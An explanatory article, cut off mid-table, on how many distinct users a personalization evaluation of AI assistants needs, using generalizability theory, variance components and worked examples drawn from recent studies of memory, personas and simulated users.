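# How many distinct users a personalization evaluation needs to support its claims

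## How personalization is evaluated and how generalizability theory reads a score

Personalization means that an AI system adapts its behaviour to what it has stored or can infer about the individual user. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini do this with memories of earlier conversations, standing instructions typed by the user, or a profile. A personalization evaluation tests whether the resulting responses suit the person who receives them. Researchers usually report the outcome as one number, such as the share of cases in which people preferred the personalized response. That number is an average over whichever users, prompts, occasions and raters the study sampled.

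Repeating a personalization evaluation with different users would give a somewhat different score. Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement statistics, estimates how much the score would vary and whether more users, prompts or raters would make it more stable. The theory developed in educational testing, where results similarly depended on which pupils, essay topics and markers were included.

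### One evaluation from start to finish

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), by researchers at Cambridge, Stanford and three other universities, describes an experiment with all the usual steps of a personalization evaluation. The first step is collecting information about each user for the system to use. Each of the 87 participants whose judgments the researchers kept had run a prepared prompt in their own ChatGPT account. The prompt drew on past sessions to produce a profile (age, occupation, location and the like), inferred preferences on ten topics, and a list of 100 recent queries. Participants could edit the profile, and they added events from the past month, aiming for thirty.

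Each new prompt came from the participant's own list, so every item (a prompt or task on which responses are scored) was something that person had asked. For each prompt, a retrieval step picked nine of the person's memories. One of three language models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5, then wrote two responses in separate calls, one with the nine memories in its input and one without. Another model screened the 100 pairs and kept the fifteen in which memory made the most substantial difference.

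The participant then saw the query with both responses side by side, labeled A and B, and compared them on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". If positive numbers favor the personalized response, this rating is a benefit score, meaning the personalized response's score minus the comparison response's score for the same user and item.

After the researchers removed failed attention checks and other doubtful answers, 821 judgments remained, between nine and ten per person. When the model was instructed to use memories where relevant, participants preferred the response with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%, and judged the two about the same in the rest. When it was instructed to bring in personal context wherever possible, they preferred the response with memory less often, in 34.6% of comparisons, and the one without in 49.3%. Because the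 queries were screened, these figures describe queries on which memory changes the answer a good deal, which may be a small part of anyone's everyday use.

Other evaluations carry out the same steps differently. For the information about the user, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) gave one group of participants a chatbot with summaries of their past sessions and another group a chatbot with a summary of an intake survey. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) attaches a coarse profile to each of its 1,000 queries, with seven entries that include age band, region and device type.

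The choice of comparison response can change the finding more than any of this. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot responses two years earlier. Each person talked with four models without knowing which was which, and rated the conversations from 0 to 100. A model fine-tuned (trained further) on everyone's ratings, with an added component for each individual, scored 5.78 points above the generic model. It scored 1.46 points above a model fine-tuned on the same ratings without the individual component. Most of the apparent benefit of personalization therefore came from training on many people's preferences, which a study using only the generic model for comparison could not have shown.

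### Who gives the score

In the experiments with ChatGPT memories and with the returning raters, users were the raters, which is the most direct and most expensive arrangement. Outside annotators are a common substitute. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) extracted facts about users from real chat histories, had language models write responses with and without the relevant facts, and asked three annotators which they preferred. The annotators judged 54.6% of the personalized responses no better than the generic ones, and they agreed only modestly, with a rank correlation of 0.325. None of them was the person in the chat history, and Zhang, Liu and August concede that the user should ideally be the judge.

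The cheapest rater is another language model. In *LUNAR* (2026), a benchmark that draws on logs of user behaviour, a model compares personalized and generic responses blind. It scores from 1 to 5 how fully each response covers the user's needs and how much real use it makes of the evidence. Model judges tend to score personalized responses higher than people do. On pairs where users had a clear preference, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that users chose the response with memory 45.0% of the time, while a GPT-5.2 judge with access to the user's memories chose it 67.2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that every model judge they tried gave higher ratings than people did. Several open-weight judges rewarded responses just for mentioning a fact about the user, which made almost no difference to the human annotators. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), five model judges remained unreliable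 across 403 scenarios even with the user's full history. When a response used too little of that history, they often noticed a fault but got its direction wrong.

The rater is part of the measurement, so a study that replaces users with a model judge changes what its score measures, no matter how many users' profiles it includes.

### What a test without memory misses

Most benchmarks leave out the user. A script sends each question separately to a model that keeps no record of earlier exchanges, then scores the reply. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) call this offline evaluation in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*. To compare it with what people get in their own accounts, they recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users, who pasted thirteen prompts into new chats and copied the replies back. Nine prompts were requests for recommendations, such as films, restaurants or credit cards.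 Two came from MMLU, a benchmark of factual knowledge, and two from ETHICS, a benchmark of everyday moral judgment. The researchers also sent the prompts many times through the API to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Replies varied far more in real accounts. Offline replies to a question about companies the user might like named Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in users' accounts. Across the accounts, replies to one MMLU question included all four answer options. The researchers then built ten simulated users by placing a stranger's chat history or an invented profile before each question, and ran 514 MMLU questions for each user. The scores varied more across these users than across ten plain repetitions. The spread was comparable to the gap of 3.7 percentage points between first and fifth place on a public leaderboard.

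The study used four benchmark questions chosen because their answers already varied offline, and about half of the people who began the survey dropped out. A chat in someone's account also differs from an API call both in memory and in the hidden instructions the company adds, and the design cannot separate these causes. The study also does not show that the varied replies suited their users any better. These weaknesses do not undermine its basic point that ten runs of a model without memory are ten observations of one user with no history, and carry no information about how replies differ between people. In a personalization evaluation, the user affects the score by shaping the response and, in the better studies, by judging it.

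### Taking a score apart

Classical test theory, the older account of measurement, writes an observed score as a true score plus an error. That one error term combines everything that makes scores inconsistent, so it doesn't show how much each source contributes. In an example from a Council of Europe text on language examinations, a candidate who happens to get a lenient teacher scores higher than one who gets a harsh teacher, and finding out how much this matters takes a separate study.

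In *Theory of Generalizability*, Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser (1963) redefined reliability as how well one can generalize from one observation to a "universe" of observations, meaning all those the evaluator would have accepted in its place. They and Nanda published a monograph in 1972, and later work relies heavily on Brennan's 2001 textbook, *Generalizability Theory*.

The simplest version of the model, with users and items, is this:

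score = overall mean + user effect + item effect + remainder

Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and the overall mean is 60. A generous user rates responses 8 points higher than the average user does, and a query about income tax gets scores 5 points below the average query. From these facts alone, we would expect the generous user to give the tax response 60 + 8 − 5 = 63. If the actual score is 70, the remainder is 7.

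Two things can produce that 7. Tax advice may be especially valuable to this user, in which case the difference would show up again next week, or the score may have come out high by chance. Telling these apart requires repeated judgments from the same user on the same item. When ten participants in the ChatGPT memory experiment judged the same pairs again after three days, they favoured the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, so a fair amount of what looks like personal taste in a single judgment is not stable.

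The user effect varies across users, and the item effect varies across items. The variance of each of the three effects is called a variance component. For a randomly chosen user and item, the variance of a single score is the sum of the user, item and remainder components. The same model applies to benefit scores, where the user effect is how much more or less than average a person gains from personalization.

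In generalizability theory, the object of measurement is what the scores are meant to distinguish. A facet is a source of variation that the evaluator samples, such as items or raters. The evaluator decides what to treat as the object of measurement and what to treat as a facet.

It also matters whether a study's design is crossed or nested. In a crossed design, every user gets the same items. NCME, a professional body for educational measurement, describes the standard case in its *Introduction to Generalizability Theory Slides* (2025), where a random sample of persons takes every item in an independent random sample of items. Wang and colleagues used a crossed design when they gave all their participants the same thirteen prompts. In a nested design, each user has their own items, as in the ChatGPT memory experiment, where people judged answers to their own queries. This is more realistic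 but harder to analyze. If one participant's benefit scores are low, the reason may be the participant, or it may be that memory could add little to the answers to their queries. Nobody else judged answers to those queries, so the item effect can't be separated from the remainder.

### From components to a coefficient

Generalizability theory uses two studies. The first, a generalizability study or G study, collects scores and estimates the variance components. In a crossed design, every user meets the same items, so item effects don't change the differences between users' averages. Suppose that each user has scored ten items and that the users' averages have a variance of 37. If the remainder, the chance variation left after user and item effects, has a variance of 70 in a single score, it contributes 70/10 = 7 of the 37. The other 30 is the estimate of user variance. For data with gaps,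 Kishore (2026) recommends a mixed-effects model in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial for language researchers. This model is a regression that treats every facet and combination of facets as a random effect. With complete data, it gave the same estimates as the classical arithmetic.

The second study is the decision study, or D study, and it needs no new data. It takes the estimated components and calculates how precise other designs would be. Its usual output is the generalizability coefficient, the share of variance in averaged scores that reflects real differences between the objects of measurement. For users crossed with items, and users as the object of measurement, the formula is

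generalizability coefficient = user variance / (user variance + remainder variance / number of items)

With the illustrative values of 30 and 70, and ten items, that is 30/(30 + 7) = 0.81. If the same users scored a second random set of ten items, their averages on the two sets would correlate at about 0.81. Changing the number of items gives the following:

| Items per user | Remainder variance in the average | Typical error in a user's average (points) | Coefficient |
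|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 8.4 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 7 | 2.6 | 0.81 |
| 40 | 1.75 | 1.3 | 0.94 |

With a single item, most of the difference between two users' scores is remainder, and a ranking of users would be close to worthless. Using ten items fixes most of that problem. Adding thirty more, three times as many as the first ten, raises the coefficient by another 0.13. It is plausible for the remainder to be more than twice the size of the user variance. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) points out that in tests of practical performance, people differ widely in how they do on particular tasks, and a person's score depends heavily on which tasks they get.

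The formula measures relative error, which is the error in comparing users with one another. It leaves out item variance because a hard set of items lowers every user's score equally. Absolute error, the error in the level of a score, also includes the item variance divided by the number of items, because a different set of items might have been easier.

Decision studies are more useful when ratings must be divided among several facets. Kishore works through artificial data in which three language models rate 120 pieces of writing under four wordings of the instructions. Repeated runs of a single model with a single wording agreed almost perfectly, at about 0.93 on a common index. When differences between models and between wordings counted as error, the coefficient for one rating was 0.74. Five runs of the same setup raised it only to 0.78, whereas four ratings, from two models with two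 wordings each, raised it to 0.88. This pattern also applies beyond the artificial data, because repetition reduces only the error from the source it samples.

Messing observes in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) that a decision study can trade off all facets within one computing budget when every facet consists of calls to a language model. Personalization evaluations with real people can't do this, because each new participant requires recruitment, consent and a new history or profile. Another prompt for an existing participant takes only a minute or two, so it is tempting to add prompts instead of participants.

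### Systems, with users among the things sampled

The formula for the coefficient does not include the number of users. More users would make the estimates of 30 and 70 more trustworthy but would not make any one user's average more precise. Leaving the number of users out is reasonable when users are the object of measurement, as people normally are in education. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) is a typical example. Thirty students of Mandarin each wrote four texts, which two human raters and seven language models scored. The analysis treated differences between students as the signal, and tasks and raters as sources of error.

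A personalization evaluation usually compares systems, such as one with memory against one without, or this year's method against last year's, rather than ranking its users. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) likewise takes the AI system as the object of measurement in benchmarks where language models act as judges. If judges differ over which system is better, adding judges averages out the resulting error, but adding items does not. The same applies to users in a personalization evaluation. If people differ in which system suits them, forty more prompts for the same ten people do not reduce the error from that difference.

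In the worked example, whether the variance of 30 is signal or error depends on what the developer wants to know. Suppose the scores are benefit scores, so that 30 is the variance between users in true average benefit. If the developer wants to find out which users gain from memory, this variance is the signal, and more items per user will make it easier to detect. If the question is whether memory helps people on average, the variance is a source of sampling error. The developer can reduce that error only by adding distinct users, meaning people (or simulated stand-ins) whose preferences are not copies of one another. How many distinct users are enough therefore depends on what the score is supposed to distinguish and which people the claim is about.

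## Which users a claim covers and what counts as a distinct user

Suppose ten people try an assistant with and without memory. With memory, three of them gain 20, 14 and 6 points, four lose 1 point each, and three lose 2 points each. The average benefit is 3 points, so the developer can truthfully report that memory helped these users on average, but not that it helped most of them, because seven of the ten did slightly worse. Anyone deciding whether to switch memory on will also want to know how it affects people who weren't in the test.

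### Five claims from one table of results

A user's true average benefit is the average benefit score that person would have over every prompt and occasion the evaluator cares about. Claims about personalization summarize these averages for some set of people, but differ in which summary they use and which people they include.

| Claim | Quantity to estimate | Population |
|---|---|---|
| The system helped these users | Mean of the true average benefits | The people in the test |
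| The system helps the average user | Mean of the true average benefits | A stated population, such as adults in Britain who pay for the assistant |
| Most users benefit | Share of people whose true average benefit is above zero | A stated population |
| A named group benefits, or no one is badly harmed | For the group, its mean benefit; for harm, the share of people who lose more than a stated limit | The named group; for harm, everyone in a stated population |
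| The system serves this particular user | That person's own true average benefit | One person, with all the prompts they may yet bring |

One of these claims can be true while another is false. In the example, the average is positive although most users lose. If nine people gained 1 point and the tenth lost 20, most would benefit but the average would be −1.1. The claim that no one is badly harmed is especially hard to support, because a study may find such a person in its sample but can't rule one out among the people it didn't sample. The table instead uses the share of people who lose more than a stated limit, which a study can estimate.

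An average score can be taken over users or over test cases. *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users who solved problems with an assistant over many sessions. It averaged each user's sessions first and then averaged over users, so every user counted equally. *PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can pick the response that better suits a written persona. It reported the share of all test cases that each model got right, so personas with more cases counted more. The difference can be large when activity is uneven. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) analyzed votes from 115 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. The busiest user had entered 380 queries and the least busy 25, so an average over queries would give the busiest about fifteen times as much weight.

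The word "users" doesn't specify a population. *PowerLens* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models adjust a phone's brightness, refresh rate and other settings to its owner's habits, and its abstract reports "high user satisfaction". The satisfaction rating, 4.2 out of 5, came from ten people who used the system for two weeks. It shows that those ten were satisfied, but extending it to Android owners in general requires assuming that the ten are representative.

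### When the tested users are the whole target

Suppose a firm tests whether an assistant's memory helps its 40 employees, and all 40 take part. The choice of users adds no error to the result, because the result is only about those 40 people. The prompts or the week of the test may still be unrepresentative. Statisticians call users fixed in this case. They call users random when the people in the test stand for others who could have taken their place, even if nobody selected them at random.

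If the firm draws lots and tests only some of its staff, the error lies in between. Its variance is

error variance from the choice of users = (user variance in benefit / users tested) × (1 − users tested / users in the population)

If the user variance is 30, for example, testing ten of the 40 employees gives an error variance of 3 × 0.75 = 2.25, or a typical error of 1.5 points. If the ten instead represent millions of subscribers, the second factor is practically 1 and the typical error is 1.7 points. Testing all 40 employees reduces the typical error to zero for a claim about the firm, but leaves 0.9 points for a claim about the millions. These last two cases use the same data and differ only in which users the claim covers.

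Herbert Clark, a psychologist who studied language, described the corresponding mistake in 1973 and named it the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Imagine an experiment in which thirty people recognize twenty nouns faster than twenty verbs. Researchers usually compared the difference with the variation between people, using a statistic called F1. This shows whether other people would probably also be faster with these particular nouns. The researchers then drew conclusions about nouns and verbs in general, for which the words are a sample too, and another twenty verbs might have been easier. A second statistic, F2, compares the difference with the variation between words. Clark proposed combining the two:

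min F′ = (F1 × F2) / (F1 + F2)

The combined value, min F′, is always smaller than either F1 (the test by people) or F2 (the test by items), so a significant result can lose its significance. Schuurman (2011), in seminar slides, shows an effect that was significant by people and marginally significant by items, but far from significant with min F′ (p = 0.195). In simulations by Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, F1 or F2 alone produced false positives at ten or more times the intended rate in extreme cases. At the usual 5% level, that is a false positive in at least half of the experiments with no real effect. They also found that min F′ is very conservative, and will miss real effects, when words differ little or people respond to the treatment in much the same way.

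Psychologists tested many people but forgot that the words in their experiments were also a sample. Builders of personalization benchmarks are more likely to make the opposite mistake, collecting thousands of prompts and forgetting that their users are a sample. The remedy for both is to model people and stimuli as random effects. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, a tutorial for psychologists, distinguishes generalizing to new participants from generalizing to new stimuli, and uses a model with a random effect for each. Running one analysis over users and another over prompts is not enough. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, on brain imaging, points out that such a pair of analyses still fails to hold false positives to the intended rate, and recommends a single model in which people and stimuli are crossed random effects.

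Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, argued that many researchers had misunderstood Clark. In Schuurman's summary of the argument, experimenters often match words across conditions, or rotate them so that every word appears in every condition, rather than drawing them at random. Differences between words then largely cancel out, and the analysis by people is sufficient. Personalization evaluations get a similar advantage when each user judges both responses to the same prompt, because a generous user rates both higher and that generosity cancels out in the comparison. But if some people gain from memory and others lose, that difference remains in the benefit scores, and it matters when the claim extends to other people.

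### Can a sample of users justify a general claim?

Tal Yarkoni made a broader version of Clark's complaint in *The generalizability crisis* (2020). He argued that a hypothesis stated in words and the statistical model that tests it should refer to roughly the same set of hypothetical observations, and that in much of psychology they don't. A personalization paper has this problem if it draws a conclusion about users but its error bars describe how results would vary with other prompts for the same few personas.

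*There is no generalizability crisis*, a reply in the same journal, rejects the diagnosis. It argues that nobody can define the universe of all possible ways to measure a psychological concept, and that the concept is more than its measurements. This objection is weak for real users, because a company can list its account holders and sample from the list. It is stronger for prompts, since no list exists of everything a person might ask, and strongest for personas that a language model made up. Those personas were not drawn from any list, so it is unclear which wider group a result with 200 of them would extend to.

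Another reply, *Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021), argues that generalization comes from theories that explain what different settings have in common, and that repeating an observation in many settings can't replace them. It adds that past observations are an unreliable guide because people's behavior changes when their knowledge changes. Both are fair points about personalization. Suppose that memory helps because it spares people from mentioning their allergies every time they want a recipe. We could then expect it to help other people with lasting facts that bear on many requests, which we couldn't infer from an average benefit of 3 points. Users who find out that the assistant remembers may also start to write shorter prompts, which would make memory more valuable than it was during the test.

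A random sample is enough to estimate the average benefit in the population it came from, at the time of the study, even if nobody knows why memory helps. Extending the result to another country, or to next year's assistant, requires some reason to think that the same mechanism will operate there. A theory of why memory helps can't establish how large the average benefit is among current subscribers, so a developer has to measure that in a sample of them.

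### What volunteers do to the result

The formula for the error assumes that chance alone decides who takes part. In a simple random sample, everyone in the population has the same chance of selection, so the participants differ from everyone else only by chance, and that difference shrinks as the sample grows. Studies of AI assistants rarely sample this way. Researchers post a notice on a recruitment platform, and the participants are whoever has an account there, sees the notice and accepts the fee.

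Suppose that a fifth of an assistant's users are enthusiasts who gain 6 points from memory, and that everyone else gains 1 point. The population average is then 2. If enthusiasts make up three fifths of the volunteers in a study, the volunteers' average is 4. With ten thousand volunteers, the estimate will be close to 4, and its error bars will be too narrow to include the true average of 2. Researchers can correct the estimate by giving enthusiasts less weight if they know how common enthusiasts are in the population. Usually they know the population's age and gender instead, which may have little to do with who gains from memory.

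People also select themselves after the study has begun. Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of their original 1,500 participants, about a third. The original group already leaned toward White, Western and English-speaking people, despite quotas in Britain and the United States. The 115 Arena users were those, out of 13,383 in the data, who had cast at least 25 votes. People who compare chatbots for fun that often are not typical chatbot users, and may well have firmer opinions about which model is better.

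Relying on volunteers doesn't bias the result much if everyone benefits by about the same amount. That is hard to assume for personalization, because the case for it is that people want different things. It is safer to limit the claim to a narrower population that the volunteers could plausibly represent, such as English-speaking members of a recruitment platform who use a chatbot every week, and to leave open whether the result holds for all users.

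### What makes two users distinct

Users are distinct if their preferences are not copies of one another, where "preferences" means whatever makes one person's benefit scores differ from another's. This definition follows from how sampling error is calculated. Dividing the user variance by the number of users is valid if each additional user is a new draw from the population, which a copy is not.

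Two unrelated people who both like short answers count as distinct users. Their agreement is evidence that the preference is common, which is what the study is meant to find out. With simulated users, the designer decides how common each preference is, so finding the same one twice is not evidence about real people.

Real users can be hard to count too. Zhang and colleagues took their chat histories from WildChat, a public collection, and used hashed IP addresses (internet addresses scrambled into codes) as approximate user identifiers. If a couple and their teenage son share a connection, their chats may appear to come from one user who wants help with a mortgage, a job application and algebra homework. A profile built from these chats doesn't fit any of the three people, and it should count as one distinct user at most. Someone who chats at home and at the office can also be counted as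 two users, because the two places have different addresses.

A person with separate work and private accounts is one distinct user. It can be worth testing both accounts, because the assistant has a different history in each and may give quite different responses. But the same person judges the responses, with the same impatience or fondness for detail, so the accounts are best treated as two situations for one user. An evaluator who counts them as two users will overestimate how certain the result is.

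### Personas and the people behind them

In other studies one annotator judges on behalf of many personas. Tao and colleagues began with 20 real user profiles covering occupation, personality type and social background. They recombined the elements, added habits and interests to produce 1,700 personas, and chose 200 by hand for the benchmark. Reviewers had removed personas that seemed unrealistic or inconsistent, though real people are often inconsistent. Language models then wrote questions for these personas and several responses to each question. Nine hired evaluators chose the response that fitted the persona best, and the majority choice counted as correct. For the harder test cases, Tao and colleagues discarded pairs of responses on which the evaluators agreed too little.

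The models under test therefore received 200 different profiles, but the verdicts came from nine people who imagined what somebody with each profile would like. If all nine wrongly believe that introverts want quiet holidays, every introverted persona will have the same error in its answer key, and adding another thousand personas won't average it out. The benchmark measures how well a model agrees with outsiders about what suits a described person, in cases where the outsiders agree among themselves. This is useful, but as a sample of people's own preferences the benchmark contains no distinct users, because none of the personas belongs to a real person. It contains at most 200 distinct simulated users, and fewer if some personas ended up with the same preferences. Tao and colleagues used a similarity score to keep the questions varied, and a similar check on the preferences would narrow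 down the number.

Two users with different biographies count as one if the score ignores biography. Suppose a simulated nurse in Lagos and a simulated retired machinist in Ohio are both instructed to want bullet points, worked examples and a summary at the end. If the score depends only on whether the assistant respects these three preferences, the second persona duplicates the first. The two would be distinct in a test of career advice, where occupation changes which answer is good.

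Mehri and colleagues came close to this arrangement. They gave each of their 100 simulated users a persona from a large public collection and three preferences chosen at random from a list of 20, such as blunt answers without pleasantries, or no more than three sentences. Twenty preferences allow 1,140 different sets of three. If every set is equally likely, 100 users will have about 96 different sets (a calculation not in the paper), so nearly all the simulated users are distinct. But about 15 of the 100 users have any given preference, and about 40% of all pairs of users share at least one. Expanding the benchmark to 1,000 users would yield about 670 different sets, and no expansion could yield more than 1,140.

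The larger problem is which population these users represent. Random assignment makes every preference equally common and almost unrelated to the others, and no known human population is like that. The simulated users are also stricter than people. They ignore even correct help until the assistant has met their preferences, and Mehri and colleagues acknowledge that real users might benefit from a response they dislike. With Llama 3.3 70B as the assistant, memory raised the share of problems solved from 41.8% to 46.4%. This result is an average over simulated users, and how well it applies to people depends on how similar they are to those users.

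Mehri and colleagues also ran a study with 19 people that is hard to classify. The participants adopted preferences like those on the list and made sure the assistant followed them. They are 19 distinct people and their satisfaction ratings are their own, but they weren't asking for what they themselves wanted, so the study provides little evidence of how well memory picks up preferences that people actually have.

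### Users and rows

A benchmark's size usually means its number of rows, which is the number of users multiplied by the items per user. Tao and colleagues report 8,298 test cases in their abstract but mention the 200 personas only in the description of the method. Mehri and colleagues write that 10,000 sessions per agent ensure a robust evaluation, but these sessions come from 100 users with 100 sessions each.

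The power-management benchmark of Feng and colleagues is the extreme case, with 240 rows and five users. The five are synthetic profiles that the researchers designed to be as different as possible: a power user, a student, a commuter, a professional and a traveler. GPT-5.4 wrote the settings that each of them would prefer. Feng and colleagues considered asking real people and decided that it would take too long. At their estimate of fifteen minutes per scenario, one person would need 36 hours to cover the 144 scenarios for a profile. (They give 180 hours per profile, which is the total for all five.)

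Memory raised the experience score (maximum 5) by 0.92 for the student and by 0.41 for the professional. The 48 tasks make each profile's figure more reliable, but there are still only five profiles. Because the designer picked them for their differences, they also can't show how much real phone owners differ. It is most sensible to treat the profiles as fixed users and apply the result only to these five invented characters.

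The next table lists nine samples of users from six papers. Where a paper doesn't state the number of rows or of items per user, the figure comes from multiplying or dividing the numbers it does give.

| Sample | Users | Items per user | Rows | Who or what judged | Broadest claim in the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | 200 synthetic personas | About 41 test cases | 8,298 | Nine hired evaluators | Even leading models can fall short on the hard cases |
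| Mehri and colleagues, benchmark | 100 simulated users | 100 sessions | 10,000 per agent | Answer accuracy and the simulated user | Memory improves collaboration over time |
| Mehri and colleagues, human study | 19 real people with adopted preferences | 3 sessions per agent | 57 per agent | The participants | Memory improves user experience "in real-world settings" |
| Zhang and colleagues | 50 real users, identified by IP address | 11 conversations | 550 | Hired annotators | People judge personalized responses no better than generic ones |
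| Kirk and colleagues, human study | 530 real people | 4 trials with four models each | 8,473 conversations | The participants | Individual preference data adds little to pooled data |
| Kirk and colleagues, simulation | 530 simulated versions of the same people | 4 trials with four models each | About 8,500 conversations | GPT-4o in the role of each participant | Simulation recovers the overall ranking of models but not individual judgments |
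| Gârbacea and colleagues | 115 real people | 59 queries on average | About 6,800 | The users | Aggregate benchmarks fail to capture individual preferences "for most users" |
| Feng and colleagues, benchmark | 5 synthetic profiles | 48 tasks | 240 | Match with settings written by GPT-5.4 | 81.7% action accuracy and 38.8% energy saving |
| Feng and colleagues, human study | 10 real people | 14 days of use | 10 questionnaires | The participants | "High user satisfaction" |

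Six papers are too few to show what is typical of the field, but the table does show that the number of rows in a dataset is a poor guide to the number of users. The benchmark has 8,298 test cases for 200 invented users, and other people judged on their behalf. The human study has a similar number of conversations, 8,473, but they come from 530 people who judged for themselves.

In the two papers that combine a synthetic benchmark with a small human study, the broadest claims about people rest on the human study. Mehri and colleagues base claims about real-world settings on 19 participants, and Feng and colleagues base claims about user satisfaction on ten. Both studies support the claim that each system helped the people who took part. To claim that it helps the average user, the researchers would have to say which population the participants represent and how much the benefit varies from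 person to person.

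## Differences between users: general leniency, particular tastes and noise

It is hard to tell from a table of scores how much the benefit of personalization varies between users, because their scores also differ for unrelated reasons. Some people rate everything highly, some like a kind of response that others dislike, and the same person often gives a different answer when asked again.

Suppose an assistant writes a short and a detailed reply to each of three queries. Ana and Ben score each reply from 0 to 100, and score them all again a week later. Each cell gives the short reply's score, then the detailed reply's. The numbers are illustrative.

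| Query | Ana, week 1 | Ben, week 1 | Ana, week 2 | Ben, week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 80 / 70 | 60 / 50 | 80 / 70 | 60 / 50 |
| Tax | 80 / 60 | 40 / 60 | 80 / 60 | 40 / 60 |
| Travel | 75 / 65 | 45 / 55 | 65 / 75 | 55 / 45 |

Ana's scores average 20 points higher than Ben's on every query. This difference is leniency, and it gives the assistant nothing to adapt to. Both prefer the short recipe, and knowing that Ana is generous doesn't change which recipe to send her.

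For the tax query, however, Ana's and Ben's scores average 60 if both get the same reply, whichever reply it is. If Ana gets the short one and Ben the detailed one, the average is 70 in both weeks. For the travel query, the same arrangement looks worthwhile in week 1, when it averages 65 instead of 60. But an assistant that learned from week 1 and did the same in week 2 would average 55, which is worse than giving both users the same reply. Their travel preferences were noise, so personalization could build only on their lasting difference in taste over the tax reply.

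### What a comparison removes

The simple model of a score had a single remainder for whatever the user and item effects left over. Dividing that remainder into taste and noise gives four parts:

score = average score of this response + user's leniency + user's taste for this response + noise

A benefit score is the difference between two scores from the same user, so the user's general leniency cancels but the noise remains. If the noise in the two scores is unrelated, its variance in the difference is twice its variance in either score.

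Leniency also cancels out less fully if some people use more of the scale than others. Someone who gives scores from 0 to 100 will seem to benefit more than someone who stays between 60 and 80, even if they have the same preferences. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) dealt with this by dividing each person's ratings by that person's typical spread within a conversation.

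The subtraction leaves differences in taste, which may apply to every subject or only to some. Averaged over both weeks and all three queries, the benefit of short replies is 10 points for Ana and −3.3 for Ben. The whole gap comes from the tax query. If Ben wants detail on every subject, the gap will remain however many queries are averaged, and it is part of the user variance in benefit. If he wants detail only about tax, the gap is user-by-item variance, and averaging over more queries will shrink it.

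### Why one answer is not enough

The week 1 scores don't indicate that Ben's preference for the detailed tax reply will last while his preference for the detailed travel reply will reverse. Adding users or queries would improve the estimate of taste and noise combined, but wouldn't show how much of the total is taste.

A second round of answers makes the calculation possible. On each occasion, subtract the item's average from every answer. This leaves each person's deviation from the average. If the noise on the two occasions is unrelated, only the lasting part of the deviations can make them vary together, so

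lasting variance = covariance between first and second deviations

If single deviations have a variance of 100 and a covariance of 60 between first and repeat answers, then 60 of the variance is lasting and 40 is noise. The lasting part consists of leniency, which shows up in a person's average over many items, and taste, which is the rest. If people remember their first answers and repeat them to be consistent, the method counts some noise as taste.

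Judgments of AI responses contain a lot of noise. In the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants chose the same response again 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had first called it much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. If every judgment has the same chance p of matching the participant's lasting preference, two judgments agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 68% when p is 0.8. This rough calculation, which is not in the paper, implies that one judgment in five goes against the participant's lasting preference.

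Ratings on a scale can be even less consistent. PRISM is the dataset from the original 1,500 participants, some of whom Kirk and colleagues later invited back. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines cases in PRISM where one person rated identical or nearly identical exchanges more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant typed "Hello" three times, got the same greeting back, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Differences this large probably don't reflect the participant's taste in greetings. Some of the difference may come from the other responses on the screen, since PRISM participants rated up to four at a time and a plain greeting looks better beside a bad one.

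Some items are noisier than others. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that when people made the same moral choices repeatedly, their answers were less stable on harder scenarios. Participants also agreed with one another much less on the scenarios where their own answers were unstable. Part of what looks like strong disagreement between people on such items is therefore inconsistency in each person's own answers.

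### A survey that asked twice

The best available measurement of all three parts comes from a survey about other subjects. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, wanted to know how well language models can stand in for particular people (poorly, as it turned out), and first had to find out how much of a person's answer anyone could predict. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which about 2,000 people answered more than 500 questions, some of them twice. Their main analysis covers 2,057 participants and 49 items, with a median of about four weeks between the two answers. They put all answers on a scale from 0 to 100 and fitted this model:

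answer = overall mean + item + person + person-by-item + person-by-occasion + item-by-occasion + remainder

The person effect is how much higher or lower someone answers in general, on both occasions. The person-by-item effect is how much higher or lower they consistently answer one question, beyond their general level. The person-by-occasion effect is the shift in someone's general level from one month to the next. Ahn and colleagues counted this shift and the remainder as noise. The shares below leave out differences between items, because those affect everyone equally. The last column is the square root of the variance.

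| Component | Variance | Share | Typical size (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 43 | 6.4% | 7 |
| Person-by-item | 371 | 54.8% | 19 |
| Noise: shift in a person's general level | 9 | 1.3% | 3 |
| Noise: remainder | 254 | 37.5% | 16 |

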